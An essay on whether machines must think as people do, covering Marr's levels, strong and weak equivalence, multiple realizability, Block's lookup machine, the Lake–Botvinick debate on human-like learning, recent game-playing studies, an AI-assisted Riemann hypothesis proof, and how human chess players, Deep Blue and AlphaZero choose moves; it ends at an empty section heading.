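# Must Machines Think as People Do? The Case for Building and Comparing Different Cognitive Architectures

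## What it means for two systems to think in the same way

Cognitive science studies minds as systems that take in information, process it and act on the result. It developed alongside the digital computer, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early cognitive scientists wrote computational models to explain how people solve problems. Their work raised the lasting question of whether a program that can do what a person does must do it in the same way. Many philosophers and AI researchers have answered no, often by appealing to multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical or computational processes can carry out the same mental function. People also differ in how they do a task. Some researchers have concluded that they should build machines with deliberately different designs, give them the same tasks and compare how they do them.

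Whether two systems think in the same way depends on whether we compare only their answers or also the steps they take to reach them. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator both find that 27 + 38 is 65. Someone who cares only about answers will say that they did the same thing, but someone who cares about the steps will probably disagree. Even with two schoolchildren, the second person would want to know how each child did the sum before deciding.

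### Three routes to 65

One way to add 27 and 38 is by columns, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and then adding 1, 2 and 3 to get 6. Another is to round 27 up to 30, add 38 to get 68, and subtract the extra 3. *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) describes the same trick with 48 + 25, which becomes 50 + 25 = 75, less 2. A machine could also look up the answer in a table, finding 65 where the row for 27 meets the column for 38.

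Researchers most often sort out such cases using three levels of analysis, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for studying any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to present-day AI. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows and the representations it works on. The implementation level concerns the physical material, such as neurons, transistors or pencil marks. The three routes to 65 are identical at the computational level, since all of them add, but no two match at the algorithmic level. Systems can also use the same algorithm on different hardware. For example, a child with a pencil and a cash register with circuits may both add column by column and carry digits.

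An algorithm here is the sequence of steps by which a system gets from input to output. A representation is the internal form in which the system holds information while working on it, and it affects which steps are easy. Carrying requires 27 to be held as a 2 and a 7 in separate places. Rounding requires some sense that 27 is close to 30. The table requires only a label that differs from all the others, so an arbitrary squiggle would work as well as "27". Representation also has a measurable effect in people. Neth and Payne cite work finding that Basque speakers, whose word for 35 amounts to "twenty and fifteen", compute 20 + 15 faster than 25 + 10, even when they see and type the sums in digits.

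The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn named two standards of comparison. *Rules and Representations* (Pylyshyn, 1988) calls two theories weakly equivalent when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. The term can also be applied to systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, as the three routes to 65 do for every sum in the table. To be strongly equivalent, two systems must also reach those outputs by the same algorithm, working on the same kind of representation.

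The gap between the standards can be very wide. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) gives the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates. It was hard to convince some users that ELIZA was not a person. In the Turing test, a judge converses with people and programs and tries to tell which is which. The judge sees only inputs and outputs, so passing the test can show at most weak equivalence.

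### What would tell the three methods apart

If all three methods always give the right answer, we can't tell from the answers which method a system used. But a method has other observable effects, and psychologists have spent decades learning how to infer the method from them.

Response time is the most familiar evidence of which method a system uses. Total time means little by itself, because a fast machine running a slow method can finish before a slow machine running a fast one. According to Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, an algorithm is distinguished by how its number of steps changes with the input. Adding two-digit numbers in columns takes two additions if nothing carries from the units and three if something does, so 27 + 38 should take longer than 21 + 34. For numbers of *n* digits, the count ranges from *n* to 2*n* − 1. If the system rounds, the time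 should depend on how close one of the numbers is to a multiple of ten, so 29 + 38 should be quick, while rounding doesn't help with 25 + 34. If the system looks up answers in a table, every sum should take equally long, as long as it can go straight to the right cell.

People take longer over some sums than others. Neth and Payne had 21 undergraduates keep a running total in their heads while single digits appeared on a screen. Adding a digit to a round number, as in 10 + 5, took 638 milliseconds on average, while crossing a ten, as in 15 + 6, took 1,298. Landing exactly on a ten (15 + 5) took 823 milliseconds and stopping short of it (15 + 4) took 935, even though the sums that stopped short involved smaller numbers. A table with equally quick access to every cell would not produce these differences. A memory that returns well-practised sums faster might produce some of them, and Neth and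 Payne suggest that people may practise sums to ten the most.

Mistakes often reveal more than response times. Someone who adds in columns and forgets to carry will get 55. Someone who rounds and forgets to compensate will get 68, or 71 if they add the 3 instead of subtracting it. A slip to the next row of the table gives 64 or 66, and a corrupted cell could give any number, but it would give the same number each time and only for that pair. One wrong answer proves little, since a person can also get 55 through carelessness, but a run of errors is stronger evidence. Pylyshyn points to BUGGY, a model of children's arithmetic from the late 1970s, built only from children's wrong answers, mostly in subtraction. Mistakes that had looked random turned out to follow from many very specific rules and subprocesses. Skilled users of the Chinese abacus are an even clearer example. Neth and Payne note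 that when these users calculate in their heads, their times depend on the number of steps the abacus would need, and misplaced beads on an imagined abacus account for their errors.

The methods differ most on larger numbers. The column method solves 4,627 + 2,938 by repeating the same routine over more columns. Rounding still works, though it helps much more with 2,998 than with 2,438. A table of every pair from 0 to 99 has 10,000 cells but doesn't include this sum. Extending the table to 999 takes a million cells, and it still fails at 1,000. A test on unfamiliar inputs can therefore reveal more about a system's method than a perfect score on familiar ones.

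One can also compare the intermediate stages. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, asked people to think aloud while solving problems. Dawson describes their best-known case, the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, an addition in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. Newell and Simon used one person's transcript to draw a graph of 238 states of knowledge and infer 14 rules for moving between them, then wrote a program that used those rules. The program accounted for about 80% of the graph. That is a close match, but a weaker test than it sounds, because the rules came from the same transcript. Pylyshyn also warns that people leave out steps when they report their thinking and sometimes make up tidy reasons afterwards.

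None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. In a classic experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a short list and then said whether a given item was on it. Their response times rose steadily with the length of the list, and Sternberg concluded that they scanned the items one after another. But exactly the same rise would occur if they scanned all the items at once and did so more slowly for longer lists, as Dawson's chapter *Cognitive Architectures* explains.

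Pylyshyn thought sceptics went much too far in concluding from cases like this that behaviour can never settle which algorithm a person uses. Suppose two theories both predict a person's response times correctly, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations the process performs. Psychologists would prefer the second theory, and he thinks they would be right. Someone could, for example, add to each sum in the addition table a record of how long people take, and make the machine wait that long before it answers. The machine would then match people on both answers and times, but it would still be looking things up, as the first sum outside its range would show. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues, however, that on this philosophical view psychologists cannot choose between rival computational models unless the states in the models line up with types of brain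 state, so research on mental procedures has to be combined with research on the brain. In practice, a claim of strong equivalence is a hypothesis that gains support as times, errors and intermediate steps all agree with it.

### Architecture and strategy

Any method relies on facilities that it does not provide. Carrying requires somewhere to keep the 1 while attention moves to the next column, and using the table requires a memory that can fetch an entry by its label. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, define an architecture as "the fixed structure that provides the frame" for the mind's processing. More specifically, a cognitive architecture consists of the fixed memories, processes and control rules within which the particular knowledge and strategies of a mind or program operate.

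Soar and ACT-R are the best-known architectures that exist as working software, and researchers use both to model human thought. Taatgen and Anderson's *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures* explains that the architecture supplies general machinery and the modeller adds what a specific task requires. A simulated fighter pilot running on Soar required more than 8,000 added rules. This leaves the modeller a lot of freedom, and Taatgen and Anderson concede that one can often model a single task in many different ways on the same architecture.

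The architecture also limits which algorithms can run. Pylyshyn's example is table look-up. On a machine that can fetch a symbol by name, the number of steps stays roughly constant however large the table grows. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that keeps its symbols in a line on a tape. When it imitates the same procedure, the number of steps rises with the square of the number of stored items. Both machines give the same answers, but the Turing machine loses the pattern of times that identified the algorithm. Pylyshyn's strictest version of strong equivalence therefore requires the same architecture as well as the same algorithm. *Levelling the Field*, also by Dawson, goes further and treats architecture as a separate level beside Marr's three.

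A strategy is one of several methods that the same mind or architecture can use for a task. Two people may have the same kinds of memory, with the same limits, and still add differently because they learned different tricks or because one of them notices that 27 is nearly 30. A single person also switches strategies. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, gave 48 students two-digit additions and asked after each one how they had solved it. When the units did not carry, the students added units and tens separately in 74% of trials. When the units did carry, that share dropped to 50% among students with little anxiety about mathematics and to 27% among those with a lot, while rounding the second number up rose from 1% of trials to 12% across the whole group. Hardly anyone reported remembering the answer. These are self-reports,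 with the weaknesses that Pylyshyn described, but the students presumably kept the same cognitive architecture when they changed strategy.

It is not always clear whether a regularity in behaviour comes from the architecture or from a strategy. Pylyshyn proposed testing this by changing what people believe about the task. If the regularity disappears in a way that makes sense given the new belief, it was not part of the architecture. Dawson recounts how this test was applied to mental images. People who memorise a map and then scan it in their mind's eye take longer to reach places that are further away, and the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn took this to reflect how the mind stores images. Liam Bannon repeated the experiment and found the same thing. He then changed the instructions so that people only had to give the compass direction from one place to the other, and distance no longer affected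 their times.

### Neural networks and language models

Engineers who work on neural networks use the word "architecture" differently, to mean the network's design: how many units it has, how they connect, and in what order signals pass between them. This design does not specify what the network has learned, so two networks with the same design can end up with different contents, and may even use different algorithms to add numbers.

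A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives from other units by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal of its own. The weights start out more or less random. To train the network, a computer feeds it an example, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these adjustments the outputs become good, though nobody has written down a rule for producing them. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Large language models have billions of weights, and *Understanding Large Language Models* observes that this makes it hard to work out what procedure produced any particular output.

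When a language model completes "27 + 38 =" with 65, Marr's levels apply to it as they do to the schoolchild, but researchers have to discover which algorithm the model uses. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now show much of the behaviour that psychologists once took as evidence that people think by manipulating symbols. If so, that behaviour is no longer strong evidence about the human algorithm. The paper maintains that symbolic theories are still useful at Marr's computational level, as accounts of the problem that people and networks are both solving.

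## The argument that machines need not think as people do

The idea that a machine might think in its own way is as old as the Turing test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. He also noted that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does", and lose the game for that reason alone.

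Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but wrote that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. He counted a pass in the machine's favour, but a failure proves little because the machine may be thinking in some other way. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, makes the same point when he calls the test one-sided (McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*).

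This protects the test but leaves open how to judge a machine that thinks well and cannot pass for a person. To pass, such a machine would have to hide its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. The answer omits the 1 carried from the tens to the hundreds, a typical slip for a person adding in columns. Turing doesn't mention the error, so it may be deliberate or his own mistake. But he did assume that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a man naturally would.

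Since then, many researchers and philosophers have argued that the human way of thinking is optional. Their case comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. What makes something an intelligent function, such as adding numbers or planning a journey, is what it achieves.
2. For most of these functions, more than one process would achieve the same thing.
3. So a machine can perform most of them without using the process that people use.

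The conclusion implies that other processes exist, but not that anyone can find them or that running them would be practical. It also covers most abilities, not all, so someone who applies it to a particular ability, such as understanding a joke, still has to show that this ability is not an exception.

McCarthy accepted both premises. He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which does not specify a method. He also wrote that "AI does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable", and that researchers may use methods that need far more computation than people can do. But when a program needed much more computation than a person to do a task equally well, he took this as a sign that its designers had not understood what the task requires. He made this complaint about chess programs.

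McCarthy also admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of his definitions, which counts a machine's behaviour as intelligent if we would call it intelligent in a human. Under that definition, human behaviour is still the standard for what a machine should achieve, though the machine need not work as people do.

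### The comparison with flight

The most popular illustration of the argument comes from aviation. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, recall that for centuries people who wanted to fly copied birds, sometimes even the beak. Around 1900 an inventor obtained a US patent for a flying suit with feathers on its wings. Hayes and Ford think copying made sense at first, because nobody knew how birds flew and people had to find out which parts mattered. But progress came when people gave up copying. The Wright brothers separated the problems of lift, stability, steering and engine weight, and solved them one at a time with whatever worked, including box kites and launch catapults. Hayes and Ford doubt that an aircraft will ever land on a branch, but aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound.

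Hayes and Ford apply the lesson to the Turing test. One winning program in the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the test, was designed to mistype a word occasionally, then backspace and correct it at human speed. They thought this was clever but had nothing to do with intelligence. In the same competition, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-constructed paragraphs.

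Their history also gives a reason to build artificial systems even if one's real interest is in natural ones. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, through experiments with artificial wings rather than by studying birds, because a real wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. They could recognise the shape in a gull's wing only after those experiments.

The comparison with flight is a good argument that imitation can be a poor research strategy. It is weaker evidence about thought, because we can see whether something is flying but disagree about what would count as thinking. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, likes the analogy but warns that it may mislead, because we understand the physical laws of flight well, while intelligence is tied to goals, values and context. Planes and birds also differ less than the comparison suggests.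 A gull and an airliner look very different, but both use aerofoils to stay up, so at that level of description they fly in the same way.

### Multiple realizability and its critics

Philosophers have debated the same issue under the name "multiple realizability". In the 1960s some of them held that a mental state such as pain is a particular brain state. Hilary Putnam replied in *Psychological Predicates* (1967) that mammals, reptiles and octopuses would then all have to be in the same physical state when they are in pain. If octopuses can be hungry, and their hunger has a different physical basis from ours, the theory is false. Putnam proposed that a state counts as pain or hunger because of its function, meaning how it relates to inputs, outputs and other internal states. Anything with the right organisation could then be in pain or hungry.

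In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in general. Economists can state laws about money, but people have paid with shell beads, banknotes and signed cheques, and no physical property unites them. Fodor concluded that psychology, like economics, can have laws that don't correspond to any neat set of physical laws.

People sometimes use Putnam's argument to support more than it does. He compared the mind to a program, and on his early view two creatures in the same mental state are in the same state of the same program, whether it runs on neurons or on something else. In terms of Marr's levels, this allows the implementation to differ but not the algorithm. The claim that machines need not think as people do requires that both can differ. Cases like the three routes to 65 are better evidence for that claim.

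Critics of multiple realizability accept that brains differ but doubt that the differences amount to different ways of doing the same thing. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers had produced much of the apparent variety by describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. "Hunger" is a loose term that fits both people and octopuses, while any difference in the neurons counts as a different brain state. The brains begin to look alike if we describe them as loosely as we describe hunger, and if we describe hunger as precisely as the neurons, it differs too, since an octopus presumably isn't hungry in quite the way we are. Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists routinely use studies of monkeys to work out what parts of the human brain do, which would make little sense if, for example, each species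 saw in its own way.

Lawrence Shapiro argued in *Multiple Realizations* (2000) that two things do the same job in different ways only if they differ in how they work. A waiter's corkscrew with one lever and a corkscrew with two wings are two ways of pulling a cork, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull it. In *The Mind Incarnate* (2004) he added that physical constraints may leave few ways to build a mind like ours. For example, neurons that deal with neighbouring parts of the visual field tend to lie next to each other, which saves wiring, and any brain that sees as we do might need a similar layout.

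Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned these ideas into a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). To pass, two systems must do the same thing, they must differ in the features that enable them to do it, and the difference must go beyond ordinary variation between individuals. Polger and Shapiro found far fewer clear cases than philosophers had supposed. In one experiment they discuss, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still respond to what they saw. However, the rewired tissue had developed some of the organisation of normal visual cortex, so the ferrets are not a clear case of vision achieved by different means.

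More recent biology offers better candidates. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition usually credited to William James, and look for examples throughout living things. In newts, eight to ten cells normally cooperate to form the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself and left the same hollow in the middle. Pezzulo and Levin say that different molecular mechanisms form the tubule in the two cases, so this seems to pass the corkscrew test. Another of their examples is less clear. Tadpoles with an eye grafted onto the tail can learn visual tasks, even though the eye's nerve runs to the spinal cord rather than the brain. The signal takes a new route, but the rest of the processing might be much the same as usual.

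The critics have made it much harder to support the second premise just by pointing at two systems that look different, but I don't think they have refuted the premise, at least for machines. Most of their evidence comes from brains that share ancestors and are made of the same kind of cells. Engineers can ignore both of those constraints, though not the ones that come from the task itself, as the aerofoil shows. We have to find out case by case how tightly a task limits the workable designs.

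### A machine that looks up its conversation

The first premise has a different problem. If only the achievement matters, anything that achieves it is intelligent, however it does so. Ned Block described a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that makes this hard to accept. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge in an hour-long Turing test types a sentence, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence the judge noticed would belong to the programmers.

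Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could type any of 1,000 sensible sentences at each turn, the list would need a million branches to cover two turns, 10<sup>30</sup> to cover ten, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe to cover 27. Some critics reply that we can't learn much about real machines from an impossible one, and that anything that passed the test in the real world would have to be doing something cleverer. This is a good reason to take passing the test seriously as evidence of intelligence. But Block's point was about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be conceivable.

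Someone who accepts Block's point can repair the premise by adding a condition on the process. For example, the premise could require a system to work out its replies from a limited store of knowledge instead of looking them up. That would rule out the giant list without requiring anything specifically human. The repaired premise is less simple, because we have to say which processes qualify, and people who agree about Block's machine may well disagree about others.

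The claim that a machine need not think like us to succeed at a task is therefore different from the claim that it need not think like us to count as thinking, though the two are easy to confuse. Block's machine would succeed at conversation, but few people would say it was thinking. A dog, as Hayes and Ford point out, would never win an imitation game, but it seems clear that dogs have some kind of cognition.

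The flight comparison supports the claim about success. It supports the claim about thinking only if "think", like "fly", applies to anything that gets the result. *Don't Be A Chauvinist About Thinking*, an essay on the website Edge, notes that people often say a computer isn't really thinking because it relies on brute force. The essay suggests that we may need to broaden our idea of thinking, as psychologists have already had to do for infants and animals. The essay also warns against the opposite mistake of taking present-day computers as the model, since human thinking draws on emotion and on other people, sometimes to its benefit.

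An engineer usually needs only the claim about success. Turing's objection, however, was about what ought to count as thinking, and success at a task alone cannot settle that question.

### The case for imitating people

Many researchers have nonetheless tried to make machines think like people. They can accept the argument above and still do this, because even if the human process isn't required, it is the one process we know works.

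Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose study of letter-and-digit puzzles is discussed above, built their General Problem Solver around 1960 with this in mind. The program compared its current situation with its goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If it could not take that action yet, making the action possible became a new goal. Newell and Simon based this procedure on the same kind of think-aloud transcripts and tested it against them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes the program as both an AI algorithm and a model of human problem solving. It also quotes Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1974 that he drew no boundary between explaining human thinking and building intelligent machines, because neither project had theories good enough to make a separation useful.

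In a 2017 article, Lake and colleagues made the best-known recent case for imitation, but they also called AI that ignores human thinking "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach". Their claim was about machines that learn the way people do, which they thought would need several things that the neural networks of the time lacked.

Lake and colleagues thought that people rely on intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Intuitive physics appears early: infants as young as two months expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Intuitive psychology lets a child watch somebody act and work out what they want. Lake and colleagues also thought that people learn by building causal models, or internal accounts of what causes what, and that they build them quickly by recombining parts they already have and drawing on earlier learning.

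The main example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" was *Frostbite*, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The neural network DQN had learned to play 49 Atari games, many of them at human level, by trial and error from the pixels and the score. After about 924 hours of play on *Frostbite*, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours. Later versions reached 96% of the gamer's score but also needed a lot of practice, and one of them was barely better than random play after two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes.

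People and DQN differed in more than speed. A person who has learned *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by a small margin to avoid embarrassing them, whereas DQN would have needed retraining. A person who sees an expert avoiding the birds can also infer that they are dangerous without first dying in the game.

A reviewer of the article objected that the comparison was unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game and DQN began with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine that is to learn like them can't either.

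This challenges the premise that most functions can be achieved in several ways, because the number of ways depends on how we describe the function. Many processes could eventually score highly at *Frostbite*, but far fewer could learn the game in minutes and then play it to lose on request. If we keep adding requirements until the function matches everything a person can do, perhaps only something very like the human process will be left. Lake and colleagues did not claim to have shown this, but it is the strongest conclusion their examples suggest.

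In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) replied on behalf of a group at DeepMind, the company that had built DQN. They accepted most of the ingredients but disputed who should supply them. Lake and colleagues had said they were agnostic about whether the ingredients were innate or learned, and Botvinick and colleagues thought this gave researchers too much licence to build knowledge in by hand. Scientists already have good theories of physics, and reasonable ones of how people attribute beliefs and goals, so they can write those down for a machine, but it is much less clear that they could do the same for Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

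Botvinick and colleagues also discussed an earlier program by Lake and two colleagues, which learned new handwritten characters from a single example. Lake and colleagues had criticised a rival neural network for needing a lot of prior training. But the designers of their own program had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, which they knew from long experience, and that experience in effect served as the program's prior training. Botvinick and colleagues preferred machines that learn their own models of the world and how to use them. Such models might differ from ours, since a model needs only to be good enough for the tasks it serves.

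### The 2017 claims in 2026

The gap in learning speed that Lake and colleagues described has largely closed, at least for games in text form. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they act. The games were simple grid worlds with unlabelled coloured objects, and players had to work out the rules. Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2017 article, also worked on this study.

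| Player | Share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| People | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful reasoning model | 65% |
| EMPA, a program with built-in concepts of how such games work | 64% |
| DDQN, a successor to DQN | 28% |

The reasoning models generally took about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. DDQN and another network trained by trial and error on each game needed orders of magnitude more. However, people saw the screen and had 60 seconds per level, while the reasoning models read a description of each position and had some general hints about games of this type.

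The models also needed more moves than people to win a level a second time. People typically needed 32, and the models needed between 45 and 88. Botos and colleagues found that some models replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their written reasoning. Larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

The results support both sides of the 2017 exchange. The reasoning models did well without any training on the games, presumably because they had already acquired broad knowledge. Lake and colleagues were right that the problem was starting from scratch. But nobody wrote that knowledge into the models by hand, so Botvinick and colleagues seem to have been right that it could be learned. We can't tell from these results whether the models hold it as causal models like ours.

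Programs with more built-in structure remain competitive. *Language and Experience* (Colas et al., 2025) tested people and one such program on ten new games, with ten lives in each. The program, which forms explicit theories of how a game works, solved all ten, while the median person solved nine. In a game that required trying combinations of objects, only a quarter of the people were as systematic as the program.

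The published evidence on intuitive physics is less favourable to machines, but it is old. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) showed clips of possible and impossible events to models that take in both video and text. Models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got no more than 54% right, close to chance. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) found that such models were weak at inferring physical rules from examples that contradicted what they had already learned. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, so these results can't show what machines lack at the end of 2026.

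Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, still argues for building machines that think as people do. He cites a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in which models could name the colours of stacked blocks but struggled to match people's judgements of whether the stack would fall. He also notes that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on a hard mathematics contest for American high school students, but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. People's abilities don't usually develop in that order, which is some evidence that the model worked differently from a person, though not that it was less capable overall.

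However, his own proposal is now much closer to his critics' position. He concedes that in every area where his approach predicts human judgements well, human scientists wrote at least part of the program's model of the world. Botvinick and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. His group now uses language models to write small, disposable world models for each new situation, and then reasons with those.

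### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Machines have recently had a striking success in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

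This shows that machines can do such deep mathematics even though they don't think as people do. Alpöge also contributed by guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof can't show whether Claude thought as a mathematician does. Lean checks that each line follows from earlier ones, not how anybody came to write them, and two mathematicians could arrive at the same proof in very different ways. The proof's enormous length isn't much of a clue either, because spelling out every step for a computer makes any proof longer.

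Claude's training makes the proof still harder to use as an example of non-human thinking. A language model learns from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics, so it may have picked up mathematicians' methods along with their results. If its process resembled theirs, the reason might be that it had learned the process from them, not that the problem required it. To find out how Claude reached the proof, researchers would need its drafts and failed attempts, and a way to examine what happened inside the network while it produced them.

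## Chess played by people and by three kinds of program

Chess is the most thoroughly studied task that people and machines perform by different processes. Psychologists had spent half a century studying how people choose moves before a computer beat a world champion. Websites now store billions of human games, mistakes included, so researchers can compare a program's moves with people's, as well as its results.

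### How strong players choose a move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Chase and Simon (1973) summarise his findings in *Perception in Chess*. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and did not look noticeably further ahead. They were much better at thinking of good moves to consider, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

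De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. His grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back correctly. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

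The master in this experiment did much worse than de Groot's masters, probably because some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions, the master got 81% of the pieces right, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%.

Chase and Simon explained the results by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player stores and recalls as one item. If short-term memory has room for about five items, a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. To find the chunks, Chase and Simon timed players copying a position that stayed in view. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, and the timing was similar when the players worked from memory. A longer pause therefore seemed to mark the start of a new chunk.

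With only one player at each level, the exact figures could easily have been different. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur there by chance, but their large advantage on real positions has held up well. On this account, masters still look ahead, and recognition guides them as they do. When a master imagines a move, the resulting position contains new patterns that suggest further moves to consider.

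### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put its speed at 200 million positions a second, against two a second for Kasparov. The figure for Kasparov is rough, but even if it were ten times too low, Deep Blue would still have been ten million times faster.

Deep Blue and the Stockfish of the 2010s belonged to the same family of programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how these programs work. They generate the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each move, then the replies to those. At the end of each line, they score the position with a weighted sum of features that human experts have chosen, such as the pieces on each side, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns.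 If captures or checks are still pending, they play them out first, since a score taken halfway through an exchange would be misleading.

The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side will choose the move that is best for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best score. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. Suppose the program has calculated that one move leads to an even game, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first.

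The number of possible positions grows very quickly as a player looks further ahead. If every position offered 20 legal moves, which is a low estimate, there would be 64 million ways to play the next three moves by each side. Deep Blue could have examined them all in about a third of a second, while a person examining two positions a second would need about a year. Deep Blue's knowledge of chess came from people, but nobody could search fast enough to choose moves the way it did.

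### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with no chess knowledge except the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. At first, these outputs are arbitrary.

The network guides a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulated line starts from the current position and follows moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages this estimate into the scores of the moves that led there. After many such lines, the program favours the move it has explored most.

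AlphaZero learned by playing against itself in this way. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

Here *z* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalises bad predictions. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities, **p**, match the proportions in which the search explored the moves, **π**. The third penalises large weights, θ, with a strength set by *c*. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to predict the search's choices improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

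AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28 and drew 72. Some critics disputed the match conditions, but Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, has since beaten Stockfish in several competitions.

AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's method "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search", because the network concentrates the search on promising moves, much as recognition does for a master. The comparison has some merit, but AlphaZero still examined about 40,000 times as many positions a second as Schaeffer estimated for Kasparov.

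### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

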